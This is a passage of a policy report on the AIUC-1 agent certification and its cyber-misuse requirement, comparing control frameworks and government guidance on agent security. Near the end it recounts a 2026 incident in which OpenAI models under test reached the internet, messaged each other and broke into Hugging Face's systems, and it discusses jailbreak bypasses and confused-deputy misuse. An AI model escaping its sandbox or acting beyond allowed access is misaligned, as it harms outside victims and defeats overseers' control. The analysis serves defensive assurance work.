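Some existing tests would reveal part of the problem. Under B001, testers try to bypass the agent's defences, and a bypass that works for one forbidden purpose often works for others. Under D004, testers look for tool calls that exceed the agent's scope, but they might not flag a scan that the product allows.

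C012 offers vendors the most direct way to get the outside test that F001 lacks. If a vendor includes assistance with cyberattacks in its C001 list of risks, C005 requires safeguards against it, C008 requires continuous monitoring for it, and C012 requires an outside test every three months. Listing the risk raises the vendor's costs, however, and vendors with weak safeguards have the least reason to volunteer. Buyers could ask to see the list, since a certificate is much stronger evidence of protection against cyber misuse if the list includes that risk.

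### Turning F001 into software rules

Companies that sell compliance software have already had to decide what F001 means in practice. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, a ready-made set of rules for filtering the inputs and outputs of AI systems, breaks it into three parts: detecting the writing of malware or exploits, blocking help with planning an attack, and flagging content about exploiting weaknesses.

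This gives an auditor something to examine, but all three rules are about content, and the 2025 campaign shows what they could miss. The attackers' agent wrote exploit code, which might have triggered the first rule. The second would have been harder to apply because the attackers kept the overall plan out of their requests. Scanning with free tools and trying stolen passwords don't fit neatly under any of the rules. The third rule would also flag a lot of legitimate work, since anyone repairing a weakness needs to discuss how an attacker could exploit it. Flagging these discussions is better than blocking them, provided that a person reads the flags.

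A second set of rules, Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Security Controls*, covers B002, B004, B005, B006 and B009. It checks for bypass attempts, including those using role-play or encoded text, and for passwords and other credentials in the material an agent handles. The password rule seems intended to prevent leaks, but it could also help against misuse, because a session containing many passwords from several unrelated organisations is hard to explain innocently.

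Aguardic also acknowledges that software cannot do all of the work. For E010, it can supply logs and records of violations, but the customer has to write the policy that the software enforces. It does not claim to cover the failure plans in E001 to E003, because an automatic first response cannot replace a plan that people have written and tested.

Written policies are easier to obtain, since Drata (2026) offers templates for all six domains, prepared with AIUC. Templates save time and probably improve the average policy. They also make documents weaker evidence, because two companies could submit nearly the same policy while only one follows it. This gives auditors another reason to treat a document about guardrails as the start of the F001 check and then ask for settings, alerts and test results.

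### The 2026 revisions

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed 26 requirements and introduced the scoping questionnaire, according to AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki. The revision also sorted evidence into four types: legal, technical, operational and third-party. For F001, these might be a contract clause prohibiting attacks, a classifier's settings, records of how staff handled alerts, and an outside tester's report. Legal evidence alone would not show that a company can stop misuse.

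The 15 April revision updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls. CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* describes the revision as a move towards approved tools, verified identities, logged actions and closer monitoring of third parties. It links the changes to MCP and A2A, two common protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other.

These changes were probably aimed mainly at hijacking and at agents that overstep their permissions, but some are also relevant to misuse. If a vendor hosts the agent and allows only approved tools, a customer cannot simply connect a password cracker. Verified identities can show which agent or service took an action, which makes logs much more useful to an investigator, but they do not show whether the person behind the agent gave a real name.

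The quarterly schedule put further revisions in July and October 2026. A certificate is valid for twelve months, so certificates based on several editions can be in use at once. A buyer concerned about cyber misuse should ask which edition the auditor used and whether F001 in that edition requires an outside test.

### Mappings to other frameworks

AIUC publishes tables, known as crosswalks, that match its requirements with those of other frameworks. CompliancePoint names three of these frameworks: ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI; the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST; and the AI Act, an EU law. AIUC-1 is meant to complement them by turning their general aims into testable controls.

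The standard also draws on industry work. Writing for Cisco and AIUC, Chang, Anderson and colleagues announced that AIUC-1 would put Cisco's AI security framework into practice. A crosswalk saves effort for a company that already follows one of these frameworks, because the same access records or supplier checks can often serve as evidence for both that framework and AIUC-1.

A match in a crosswalk means that two documents cover the same subject, but their requirements may be very different. A company can have an excellent ISO 42001 management system, with named owners and regular reviews, but no classifier that would detect a break-in. The reverse is also possible. For F001, the most important evidence is how the agent behaves when someone tries to misuse it, and a company is unlikely to have that evidence from a management audit.

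## How a company earns and keeps an AIUC-1 certificate

For an AIUC-1 certification, an audit firm accredited by AIUC assesses the vendor's controls, and AIUC tests the agent. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the firm's assessment. AIUC describes this process in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. The submission also reproduces the requirements and controls of the July 2026 edition of AIUC-1, including the controls under F001, the requirement on cyber misuse.

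### From scoping to certificate

Sigman (2026) writes in *What is AIUC-1?* that most organisations need around four to eight weeks for the process. Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited.

The vendor first decides which agents the certificate will cover. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, meaning those that make the most decisions on their own, access the most sensitive data or would do the most damage if they failed. AIUC's staff then carry out a gap assessment. They review the vendor's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures to find anything the standard requires that is missing. Next they help the vendor fill the gaps, which can mean rewriting a policy or building a new safeguard.

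After these fixes, AIUC tests the agent in production with attacks modelled on real threats. The accredited firm then examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms to the standard. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that also audits against AIUC-1, the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs. This gives the auditor much better evidence than written policies would.

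Four to eight weeks is a short time to earn a certificate. Software suppliers often give business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant attests to the supplier's general security controls. The more demanding type usually covers at least three months of operation. An AIUC-1 auditor who arrives in week six can confirm that a new safeguard exists and read the first few weeks of its logs, but can't tell whether staff will still be reviewing its alerts in six months.

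The certificate lasts twelve months. AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every quarter, and the vendor goes through a new review each year. Vendors can add the certificate to their entries in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that contributes to the standard.

This schedule is weaker for cyber misuse than for other risks because the evidence for F001 is mainly documents, which the auditor reads once a year, and the quarterly tests cover other requirements. A vendor that changes models in the second month could keep an outdated F001 file for another ten months, although the July edition of E004 lists model selection among the changes that need approval. In its submission, AIUC advised financial institutions to go further and reassess an agent after a change of model, tools or safety settings, or when someone discovers a new capability. Buyers could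 require the same reassessments in their contracts with certified vendors.

### What the tests cover

Certified companies often publish the number of tests they underwent. UiPath, which sells office automation software, announced "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios", according to AI Era. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests of a single product. Sensiba writes that testing involves thousands of adversarial prompts before AIUC issues a certificate.

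None of the tests these companies name involves a user trying to break into someone else's network. Sigman lists hallucinations, prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs, and says there are others. KPMG's examples include hallucinations, content safety, prompt injection and "high-risk domain interactions", a vague phrase that could cover many things. The July edition, like January's, makes outside tests mandatory for six requirements, which still don't include F001.

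The adversarial tests under B001 come closest to testing for cyber misuse, since AIUC's examples include simulated malicious tool calls as well as attempts to find a bypass. A test for cyber misuse would continue after a successful bypass to check whether the agent then scans a network and breaks in, and whether anyone at the vendor notices.

A large number of test scenarios can't make up for a missing category. Two thousand scenarios may include hundreds of wordings of the same attack, and an agent that only answers the phone could pass all of them without having a chance to attack a server.

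### An illustration: a coding agent meets F001

Millrace, a vendor invented for this example, has 40 employees and sells a coding agent that runs on a large developer's commercial model. Customers describe a task, and the agent works on it in a sandbox on Millrace's servers, where it has a terminal and an internet connection.

AIUC sorts the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". The only "should" under F001 is the model developer's results from testing offensive cyber capabilities and mitigations. Detecting and blocking malicious requests is a "may". Elsewhere in its submission AIUC calls one of the "mays" supplemental, so Millrace could apparently meet F001 in an afternoon by filing the developer's published test results.

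This is even more lenient than the phrase "implement or document guardrails" suggests. It is also hard to reconcile with AIUC's advice to regulators that an assessment limited to the underlying model "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled".

Suppose Millrace wants to do better and writes seven controls.

| Control | Where it runs | Evidence for the auditor |
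|---|---|---|
| Keep the developer's cyber test results for the exact model in use (F001) | Compliance files | The results; a production setting with the same model version |
| Block requests for malicious code, attack plans and help with exploits (F001 "may"; B005) | Millrace's servers, before the model | Rules and score limits; a week of blocked requests |
| Score whole sessions and pause any that resemble a break-in (E010) | Millrace's servers, alongside the agent | Score limit; alerts and the reviewer's decision on each |
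| Allow connections only to approved code sites and to domains the customer has proved it controls (B006) | The sandbox's network gateway | Gateway rules; log of refused connections; a live attempt |
| Check, limit and log every tool call (D003, E015) | Between the model and the terminal | List of approved tools; rate limits; a log linking each command to a customer and target |
| Prohibit unauthorised attacks and close accounts that carry them out (E010) | Customer contract; support team | The policy; records of closed accounts |
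| Warn victims, tell the model developer and preserve logs (an addition to the E001 plan) | Staff on call | The plan; notes from a rehearsal |

F001 apparently requires only the test results. Millrace would need some version of several other controls anyway, because other requirements include them. E010 is probably the most useful of these requirements. In the July edition, its controls refer to prohibited use by "end-users", which would include customers, and call for tools that detect violations. AIUC's examples of prohibited use do not mention attacks on other people's computers, but if Millrace adds such attacks to its policy, it also has to look for them.

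Suppose a customer asks the agent to find every machine on a hospital's network that runs outdated software, and says the hospital hired them. The filter allows the request because honest security testers ask for the same thing. The agent writes a scanning command. The gateway blocks the connection because the customer never proved control of the hospital's domain, and the attempt raises the session's score above the limit. A Millrace employee asks to see the contract. If the customer has one and the hospital confirms it, Millrace unblocks the hospital's addresses until the job ends. Otherwise, it closes the account.

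The gateway provides most of the protection in this example, and Millrace controls it only because Millrace hosts the agent. If Millrace also sold a version that ran on customers' laptops, the same command from that version would reach the hospital. The filter and the session scores might still work if the laptop version sent its traffic through Millrace's servers. The auditor would therefore need to know which version the certificate covers.

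For the hosted version, the auditor could conclude that the test results matched the model in use on the day of the audit and that the gateway refused a forbidden connection. The auditor might also find from the log that, in one sampled week, employees reviewed 38 of 40 alerts within a working day and missed the other two.

The auditor could not determine how many attacks score too low to raise an alert, or whether the developer's safeguards still work inside Millrace's product. Millrace could narrow both gaps by listing cyberattacks under C001, which would trigger the outside test under C012. This might not also trigger continuous monitoring under C008, because AIUC's submission treats C008 as optional, along with C007, which covers alerts for human review.

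A competitor could also meet F001 by filing the developer's results, even if it did nothing else about misuse. A buyer would have to read the audit report to tell the two companies apart.

### What certified companies have published

The companies that have announced certificates sell different kinds of products. AI Era lists ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and Fin, Intercom's customer service agent. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that Schellman had audited its agents, which accounting firms use in their own audits. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that KPMG followed in August and that BlackLine, which sells software for companies' finance departments, followed in November.

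The companies' accounts of their own practice are mostly about risks to customers. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* names data leakage, hallucinations, prompt injection, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and weak escalation controls as the common risks in customer service. That list is sensible for an agent that answers questions about orders. Schellman writes that UiPath valued testing its guardrails against a wide range of threats. A buyer would learn more from how many tests an agent failed, and what the vendor changed afterwards, than from how many it took.

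A certificate can cover a single product. KPMG's covers only aIQ Capture, a platform the firm developed, and is not evidence about any other agent KPMG uses or sells. KPMG describes itself as the first Big Four firm to be certified, Fieldguide as the first platform for audit and advisory work, and BlackLine as the first for financial operations. The certificate is evidently good marketing at present, so vendors have a reason to seek it even before many buyers demand it.

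None of these companies mainly sells coding agents, the products for which F001 matters most. But the standard has been moving towards coding agents. Since January, AIUC has added A008, on leaked passwords and other secrets, and B010, on secure patterns in generated code. B010 is meant to keep agents from writing vulnerable code and does not cover agents that write attacks.

### Zeltser's objections

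Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes several weaknesses in the scheme's design. One is that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows the audit will cover. Millrace could certify its hosted version and then advertise the certificate to people who buy the laptop version.

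AIUC has proposed two definitions to the Financial Stability Board that could help fix this. One is of "AI agent" and the other is of "operating envelope", meaning the users, tools, environments and actions approved for a system. If every certificate included the system's operating envelope, buyers could at least see what the vendor had left out.

Zeltser also objects that the vendor chooses the auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Schellman, for example, says that UiPath picked it partly because of their long-standing relationship across several certifications. An auditor who already knows the system will probably find some problems faster, but a firm that does several audits for one client also has more business to lose if it reports problems.

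Vendors now have more auditors to choose from. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, Sensiba (2026) became fully accredited in November, and the British standards body BSI advertises the certification in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Competition should lower prices and make the scheme less dependent on Schellman, but it also lets a vendor who finds one auditor too strict try another. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), asked in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors, although she was writing about a White House agreement. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, whereas auditors of ISO 42001 work through accredited certification bodies.

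Zeltser considers the incentives around AIUC the most serious problem. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on certification. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

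The process Sigman describes creates another conflict of interest, because AIUC helps the vendor fix its gaps and then tests the result. Accountants call this a self-review threat, since people tend to judge work they helped produce leniently. The separate audit firm reduces the problem for documents and settings, but AIUC still runs the technical tests.

AIUC also has ties to companies that its standard affects. ElevenLabs is both a certified vendor and a technical contributor to the standard. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among AIUC's early investors. One of AIUC's founders was Anthropic's first product hire. F001 lets vendors rely on tests by model developers such as Anthropic. There is no sign that these ties shaped F001, and a company like Millrace could hardly test a model's offensive abilities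 as well as its developer can. A certifier should still disclose such ties to buyers.

Finally, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains. This now seems too harsh for safety, since the July edition calls for working filters against harmful and off-topic outputs and for quarterly outside tests of both. He is right about society, where the only "should" under F001 is a set of test results, and F002, on catastrophic misuse, has the same structure.

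AIUC has been fairly open about some of this. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment, and that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". It also said that assessors' independence and conflicts of interest should be transparent. These are good principles, but AIUC still has the same combination of roles.

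### Whether insured losses discipline AIUC

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders answer the comparison with rating agencies by arguing that AIUC also sells insurance, so losses on certified agents would hit it directly. This is a real difference, because a rating agency kept its fee when a bond it had rated highly failed, while an insurer in the same position has to pay.

How well the argument works depends on which losses the insurance covers. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles start-ups, lists losses from hallucinations, data leakage, intellectual property problems, harmful or defamatory outputs and faulty tool actions. It also says the price depends on the audit. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, a post about the company's latest fundraising, adds jailbreaks to the risks an underwriter would price. He thinks insurance disciplines companies faster than any framework document,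 and advises executives to ask what the insurer has excluded.

Harm to outsiders from a customer's cyberattack is on neither list. The insurance does seem to cover harm to some third parties, since a defamatory output usually harms someone other than the vendor. But when a customer uses an agent to steal from a stranger, "faulty tool actions" doesn't fit well, because the tools worked as the customer intended. Jailbreaks are a closer match, because an attacker often needs one, but the policy's wording determines whether the insurer would pay for the resulting break-in.

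Even a generously worded policy might not lead to many claims, because liability insurance pays only when the insured company is legally responsible for the harm. The victim would have to learn which agent the attacker used, then persuade a court that the vendor owes damages as well as the criminal. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic notified the affected organisations. A vendor with poor monitoring would have nothing to tell them, so it might face fewer claims than a careful one. If such claims rarely succeed, AIUC loses little by certifying a vendor with weak cyber safeguards, and the founders' argument barely applies to F001.

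The argument also assumes that AIUC bears the losses itself. Companies that design and sell insurance often place the policies with a separate insurer, which pays the claims. If AIUC works this way, bad certificates would still lose it commission and damage its reputation, but that would hurt it less than paying the claims.

A vendor's other insurance may not fill the gap. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that policies that do not mention AI could leave claims in dispute, including claims over third-party risks. A buyer, or a vendor considering AIUC's policy, should ask whether the policy covers a customer's deliberate attack on someone else. If it does, AIUC's reply to Zeltser is much stronger.

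### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026, AIUC and the accountants' body AICPA announced a certification that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). AIUC-1 is a new private standard, while many corporate buyers already know SOC 2, which the AICPA governs.

Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes practical sense because safeguards against misuse depend on both. SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls, such as who can change production systems, and AIUC-1 covers the agent. If any Millrace employee could switch off the network gateway without approval, its rules would offer little protection, and a SOC 2 audit is a good way to find that weakness.

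It may also help with the independence of auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants are well suited to assess AI systems because objectivity and independence guide their work and a strict licensing regime enforces both. A licensed accountant who signs a careless report can lose their licence, a heavier penalty than losing AIUC's accreditation. But accountants already work under these rules when they produce SOC 2 reports, and Zeltser saw the problem of "fast and easy" audits there.

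His other objections mostly remain. Under SOC 2, too, the vendor describes the system that the auditor will examine, so it keeps much of its control over scope. Adding a SOC 2 report does not by itself take testing, certification or insurance away from AIUC, or add a test to F001. Bramwell reports that the partners describe the offering as a review of "business risk", but a cyberattack on a stranger is a business risk to the vendor only if it is likely to harm the vendor in some way.

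## Control catalogues and government guidance on agent security

AIUC-1 has a requirement about users who attack outsiders. Most of the better-known catalogues and codes that companies use alongside it do not, because they come from information security, which focuses on protecting the company's own system. Many of their controls still make misuse harder, since an agent with very limited access is of little use to an attacker. The effect depends largely on whether the attacker is an employee, a customer or someone running the agent on their own computer.

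### Standards for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of any particular agent.

However, clause 6.1.4 of the standard requires the organisation to assess how the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of its AI systems could affect people and society. After the 2025 espionage campaign, a company selling a coding agent would find it hard to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable. Annex A lists controls that could follow from such an assessment, including A.5.5 on societal impacts, A.6.2.8 on event logs and A.9.4 on keeping to the system's intended use.

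However, the organisation selects its controls based on its own risk assessment, and the standard does not specify how many attacks a safeguard must stop or how quickly staff must respond. An auditor might well be satisfied with an assessment that names cyberattacks, a decision to rely on the model developer's safeguards, and the minutes of the meeting that approved that decision.

The AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, is more specific about who has to do what. Version 1.1 has 18 domains and sets out separate duties for four roles. A model provider trains and distributes models, an orchestrated service provider hosts models and connects them to other services, an application provider builds the product, and a customer uses it. These roles correspond roughly to the model developer, a cloud platform, the agent vendor and the deployer. This division makes it easier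 for an auditor to decide whose safeguard to examine than it is under AIUC-1's F001.

The matrix's audit controls would also help with some of the weaknesses of annual certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover these four:

| Control | What it requires | Bearing on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A&A-02 | Independent assessment at least once a year | The guidance includes adversarial testing "where applicable" |
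| A&A-03 | Assessments based on risk, and again after significant changes | A new model counts as a significant change |
| A&A-05 | A process for managing audits and their evidence | Evidence includes logs of model use and tests of outputs |
| A&A-06 | A plan for fixing what the audit finds | Ranking of findings takes "potential for misuse" into account |

A&A-03 is probably the most useful of these controls, because a vendor that replaced its model two months after an audit would need another audit. A&A-06 mentions misuse directly but offers little protection, because it ranks problems only after an auditor has found them, which won't happen if nobody tests whether the model will help with a break-in.

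The Cloud Security Alliance opened its certification programme, STAR for AI, in October 2025 with two levels. The first requires a company to answer a questionnaire based on the alliance's AI Controls Matrix and publish the answers. The second also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. At launch, neither level required anyone to test the product by trying to misuse it.

### A code that leaves misuse out of scope

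The UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, sets out thirteen principles. ETSI, a European standards body, used it as the basis for a technical specification (TS 104 223) and later a European standard (EN 304 223).

The government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, to explain how companies can follow the code. Misuse of AI systems is outside the scope of his *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, but he expects some overlap and lists seven measures that could help against misuse, including cyberattacks: human oversight, access control, threat modelling, risk assessment, monitoring of prohibited uses, logging and rate limits.

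Most of these measures can work against misuse only if a company adjusts them for that purpose. Provision 6.2 of the code, for example, requires developers who sell access to a model to protect it from attacks by customers, and limiting how fast a customer can send requests is one way to do this. One such attack is copying the model's behaviour, which can take an enormous number of requests. The 2025 espionage campaign needed only thousands, spread over many accounts, so a limit set to prevent copying could easily have let the whole campaign through.

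Provision 12.1, which requires operators to log what the system and its users do, is more useful because an investigator can use the same log whether the user attacked the model or used it to attack someone else. Monitoring of prohibited uses is the only one of the seven measures directly about what users do with the system, and it helps only if the operator prohibits unauthorised attacks.

The guide works through four scenarios: a chatbot, a fraud detector, a company selling access to a large model, and a small organisation releasing an open one. None of them is an agent with a terminal. Sotiropoulos also leaves out how an assessor would verify each provision, because standards bodies have a separate process for that. The code reasonably leaves out misuse because it is about security, but a buyer who sees "AI" and "cyber security" in its title could easily assume it covers attacks by users.

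### Controls written for agents

The *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* comes from a team at GovTech, the agency that builds the Singapore government's digital services. It describes the team's purpose as improving how the government develops and uses AI. Most of the users the team has in mind are therefore probably public servants or people using government services, and few of them have any interest in attacking a company overseas.

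The framework assigns controls based on what an agent can do, such as run code, search the web or change system settings. An agent with more capabilities gets more controls. For cyber misuse, capabilities are a better starting point than the sensitivity of the data the agent handles.

Misuse gets lost at the next step. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, build each risk from an element of the system, a way of failing and a resulting harm. They give three ways of failing:

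- The agent performs badly or pursues the wrong goal.
- A malicious person tricks the agent into departing from its intended behaviour.
- A tool or resource breaks, or someone compromises it.

An attacker who uses a bypass fits the second description. An attacker who asks a coding agent to scan a network, and gets the scan the product can provide, fits none of them, because nothing has failed. The list of harms includes agents that facilitate crime, so the framework covers the result of misuse but not its most ordinary cause. A company that followed the method literally might never record the risk.

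The organisation might also give the risk a low score. It rates each risk from one to five for impact and likelihood, then sets thresholds below which it can ignore a risk. In one example, scoring reduces the possible risks of an agent that builds web apps for non-programmers from 48 to 25. Khoo and colleagues suggest judging impact by the field of work, the use of the agent, the sensitivity of its data and the importance of the system, all of which describe the organisation's own situation. An attack on a stranger would count mainly through the damage to the organisation's reputation, unless the team also counted the victim's losses.

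The controls are more promising. LatticeFlow's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a copy of the December 2025 edition, lists 46 risks and 108 controls. The 108 seems to include repeats, since human approval for high-impact actions (CTRL-0006) appears under five risks. The copy also seems to pair some controls with the wrong risk, such as a filter against unqualified medical or legal advice listed under offensive content. Anyone using the pairings should check them against GovTech's own register.

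CTRL-0073 requires a list of commands that the agent may not run, and GovTech's examples include network scanning tools. The block applies where commands run, so it works even if a user has manipulated the model into cooperating. But an agent that can write code can also write its own scanner, which would not be on the list. CTRL-0069 addresses this by running the agent's code in an isolated environment that blocks network access by default, so the new scanner could reach only approved addresses.

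CTRL-0040 limits how much an agent can do, for instance to 50 calls per task or three sub-agents. GovTech's reason is that an agent could otherwise avoid notice by spreading malicious work over many operations, as the 2025 attackers did across sessions and accounts. A per-task limit would have slowed the attackers, but they could have opened more tasks. Many legitimate programming jobs also need more than 50 calls.

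The framework groups controls into three levels, from those that every organisation must adopt to best practices for high-risk systems. Khoo and colleagues warn that some risk will remain even with several controls in place, partly because filters trained on past bypasses may not recognise new ones.

The United States has a much older catalogue, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, which federal agencies use to choose security controls for their computer systems. An overlay selects controls from this catalogue and adapts them to one kind of technology. In August 2025, NIST proposed a project called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". It planned one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. In January 2026, NIST (2026) included the project in a list of its projects.

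The catalogue already contains a control that applies well to cyber misuse. SC-7(9) requires an organisation to detect and deny outgoing traffic that threatens external systems, and to identify the internal users behind it. NIST wrote it long before AI agents, for networks where an employee or an infected computer might attack someone outside. It is not in NIST's standard baselines, so an agency must comply only if the agency or an overlay selects it. Including SC-7(9) in the agent overlays would add a requirement to protect outsiders from an agent's own users, and auditors already know how to check it.

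### Guidance for organisations that adopt agents

In May 2026, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI* with its counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

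The guidance lists recommendations under headings such as identity management, isolation and monitoring. It has no control numbers and does not specify what evidence would show compliance, so an auditor would first have to turn each recommendation into a testable requirement.

The document mainly covers attacks on agents and agents that behave unexpectedly, but one scenario involves a malicious insider. A company gives an agent broad permission to install software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete logs, even though the employee's do not.

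In a related pattern, which security specialists call a "confused deputy", someone with few rights gets a trusted program with more rights to act for them. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker uses a purchasing agent this way to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because the trusted agent carried out every action.

The agencies observe that industry reports concentrate on "platform misuse rather than threats unique to agentic AI", and they want more work on threats to agents. They evidently regard misuse as the better-covered subject, which may be true of published threat reports but not of these control catalogues.

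Some of the advice would also protect outsiders. The agencies recommend human approval for actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as sending traffic out of the network. They also recommend limits that interrupt long-running tasks and "disrupt malicious workflows". An agent that needed a person's approval before contacting each new outside address would be poorly suited to scanning the internet, unless the attacker was the one giving approval.

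### When the authorised user is the attacker

Four controls appear in nearly all of this material: least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), agent identity (giving each agent its own credentials), sandboxing, and logging. All four limit the damage when an outsider hijacks an agent. How much they help against misuse depends heavily on who the attacker is. The codes in the table are from GovTech's framework and NIST's catalogue.

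| Control | Dishonest employee | Dishonest customer of a hosted agent | Attacker running their own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (CTRL-0029, AC-6) | Works well if the agent never has more rights than the person asking | Protects the vendor's systems; a coding customer still gets a terminal | No effect |
| Agent identity (CTRL-0030, IA-9) | Shows which agent acted; a separate record must show who asked | The same, and the customer's name may be false | No effect |
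| Sandboxing (CTRL-0069, SC-7) | Protects outsiders; does less for internal systems the agent must reach | Works well if the vendor restricts outside connections | The attacker sets the rules |
| Logging (CTRL-0043, AU-2) | Good evidence if the employee cannot alter the log | Good evidence if someone compares accounts | Only the model developer's log, if there is one |

In the patching scenario, least privilege would have stopped the employee if the agent had checked the employee's rights before deleting anything. But the three preventive controls would not stop a firewall administrator who is allowed to delete logs and asks the agent to do so to hide a theft. The agent has the right permissions and a valid identity, it stays inside its sandbox, and every action matches the administrator's job.

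Review by a second person helps against the administrator. The six agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it, and keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs. The administrator would then need an accomplice or a careless colleague. The agencies also suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes. This safeguard is weaker, because a false explanation that gets past one agent may also get past others running on the same model.

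Identity controls can seem more useful against misuse than they are. CTRL-0030 requires a unique identity for every agent, so that a company can trace and shut down one agent without disturbing the rest. This helps after a hijacking, when investigators mainly need to know which agent the outsider took over, but in a misuse case they need to know who gave the instruction. CTRL-0043 is more helpful here because it requires a record of each tool call with its arguments, the caller's identity and whether the system authorised it. If the record lists only the agent as the caller, however, it does not identify the attacker who instructed the agent.

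The protection a hosted agent's sandbox gives depends on which system the vendor intends to protect. A sandbox that protects only the vendor's servers can leave the agent with unrestricted internet access, and many coding agents need some access to download packages. That sandbox may be adequate for a hijacking audit, but an auditor testing for misuse would ask the agent to connect to a machine that the customer does not own.

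### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The US government's most detailed recent guidance on containing agents came after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, during a test of the models' hacking skills.

The test was meant to show the most the models could do, so OpenAI (2026) had reduced their tendency to refuse cyber tasks and left off the classifiers that protect its public products. The models reached the internet through a service for installing software packages. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

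OpenAI could have found the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had established that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had a security alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

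OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about dangerous actions "that no human directed". It responded with more isolated sandboxes, tighter internet restrictions, stricter access controls on model weights and more automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning.

The classifiers OpenAI uses against attacks by customers might have stopped this attack too. Switching them off was understandable in a test of maximum ability, but it left the sandbox as almost the only safeguard against models that were unusually good at escaping sandboxes.

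### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NSA (2026) announced practices it had written with NIST and CISA for handling such incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as voluntary and as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests.

NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The document uses "super intelligence agent" to mean an AI system that acts on its own towards a goal, which includes what most people call an AI agent. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to deployers.

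The definition of an "SI control incident" excludes misuse because it covers only significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's rules or security measures. According to a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed. An attack that a customer requests would too.

Even so, the practices fit misuse better than most security catalogues do. NIST points out that in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. In misuse, the agent is also the source of the harm. Several practices therefore need little or no change:

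- Practice 1.5 limits an agent's network access, where possible to a strict list of approved destinations, and sends the traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Practice 1.7 requires a quick way to block or terminate an agent.
- Practice 1.8 tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in security controls often. A vendor should expect the same when a hostile customer is directing the agent.
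- Practice 2.2 calls for drills, which could easily include an attack by a paying customer.
- Practice 2.3 calls for a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident.

The reporting channel would help fill the gap AIUC-1 leaves for victims who are not customers. Someone who finds an agent in their network may not know whom to call. Hugging Face noticed the OpenAI models before OpenAI knew what they had done, so a victim's report can be the first useful warning. Practices 8 and 9, on coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, are just as relevant to misuse.

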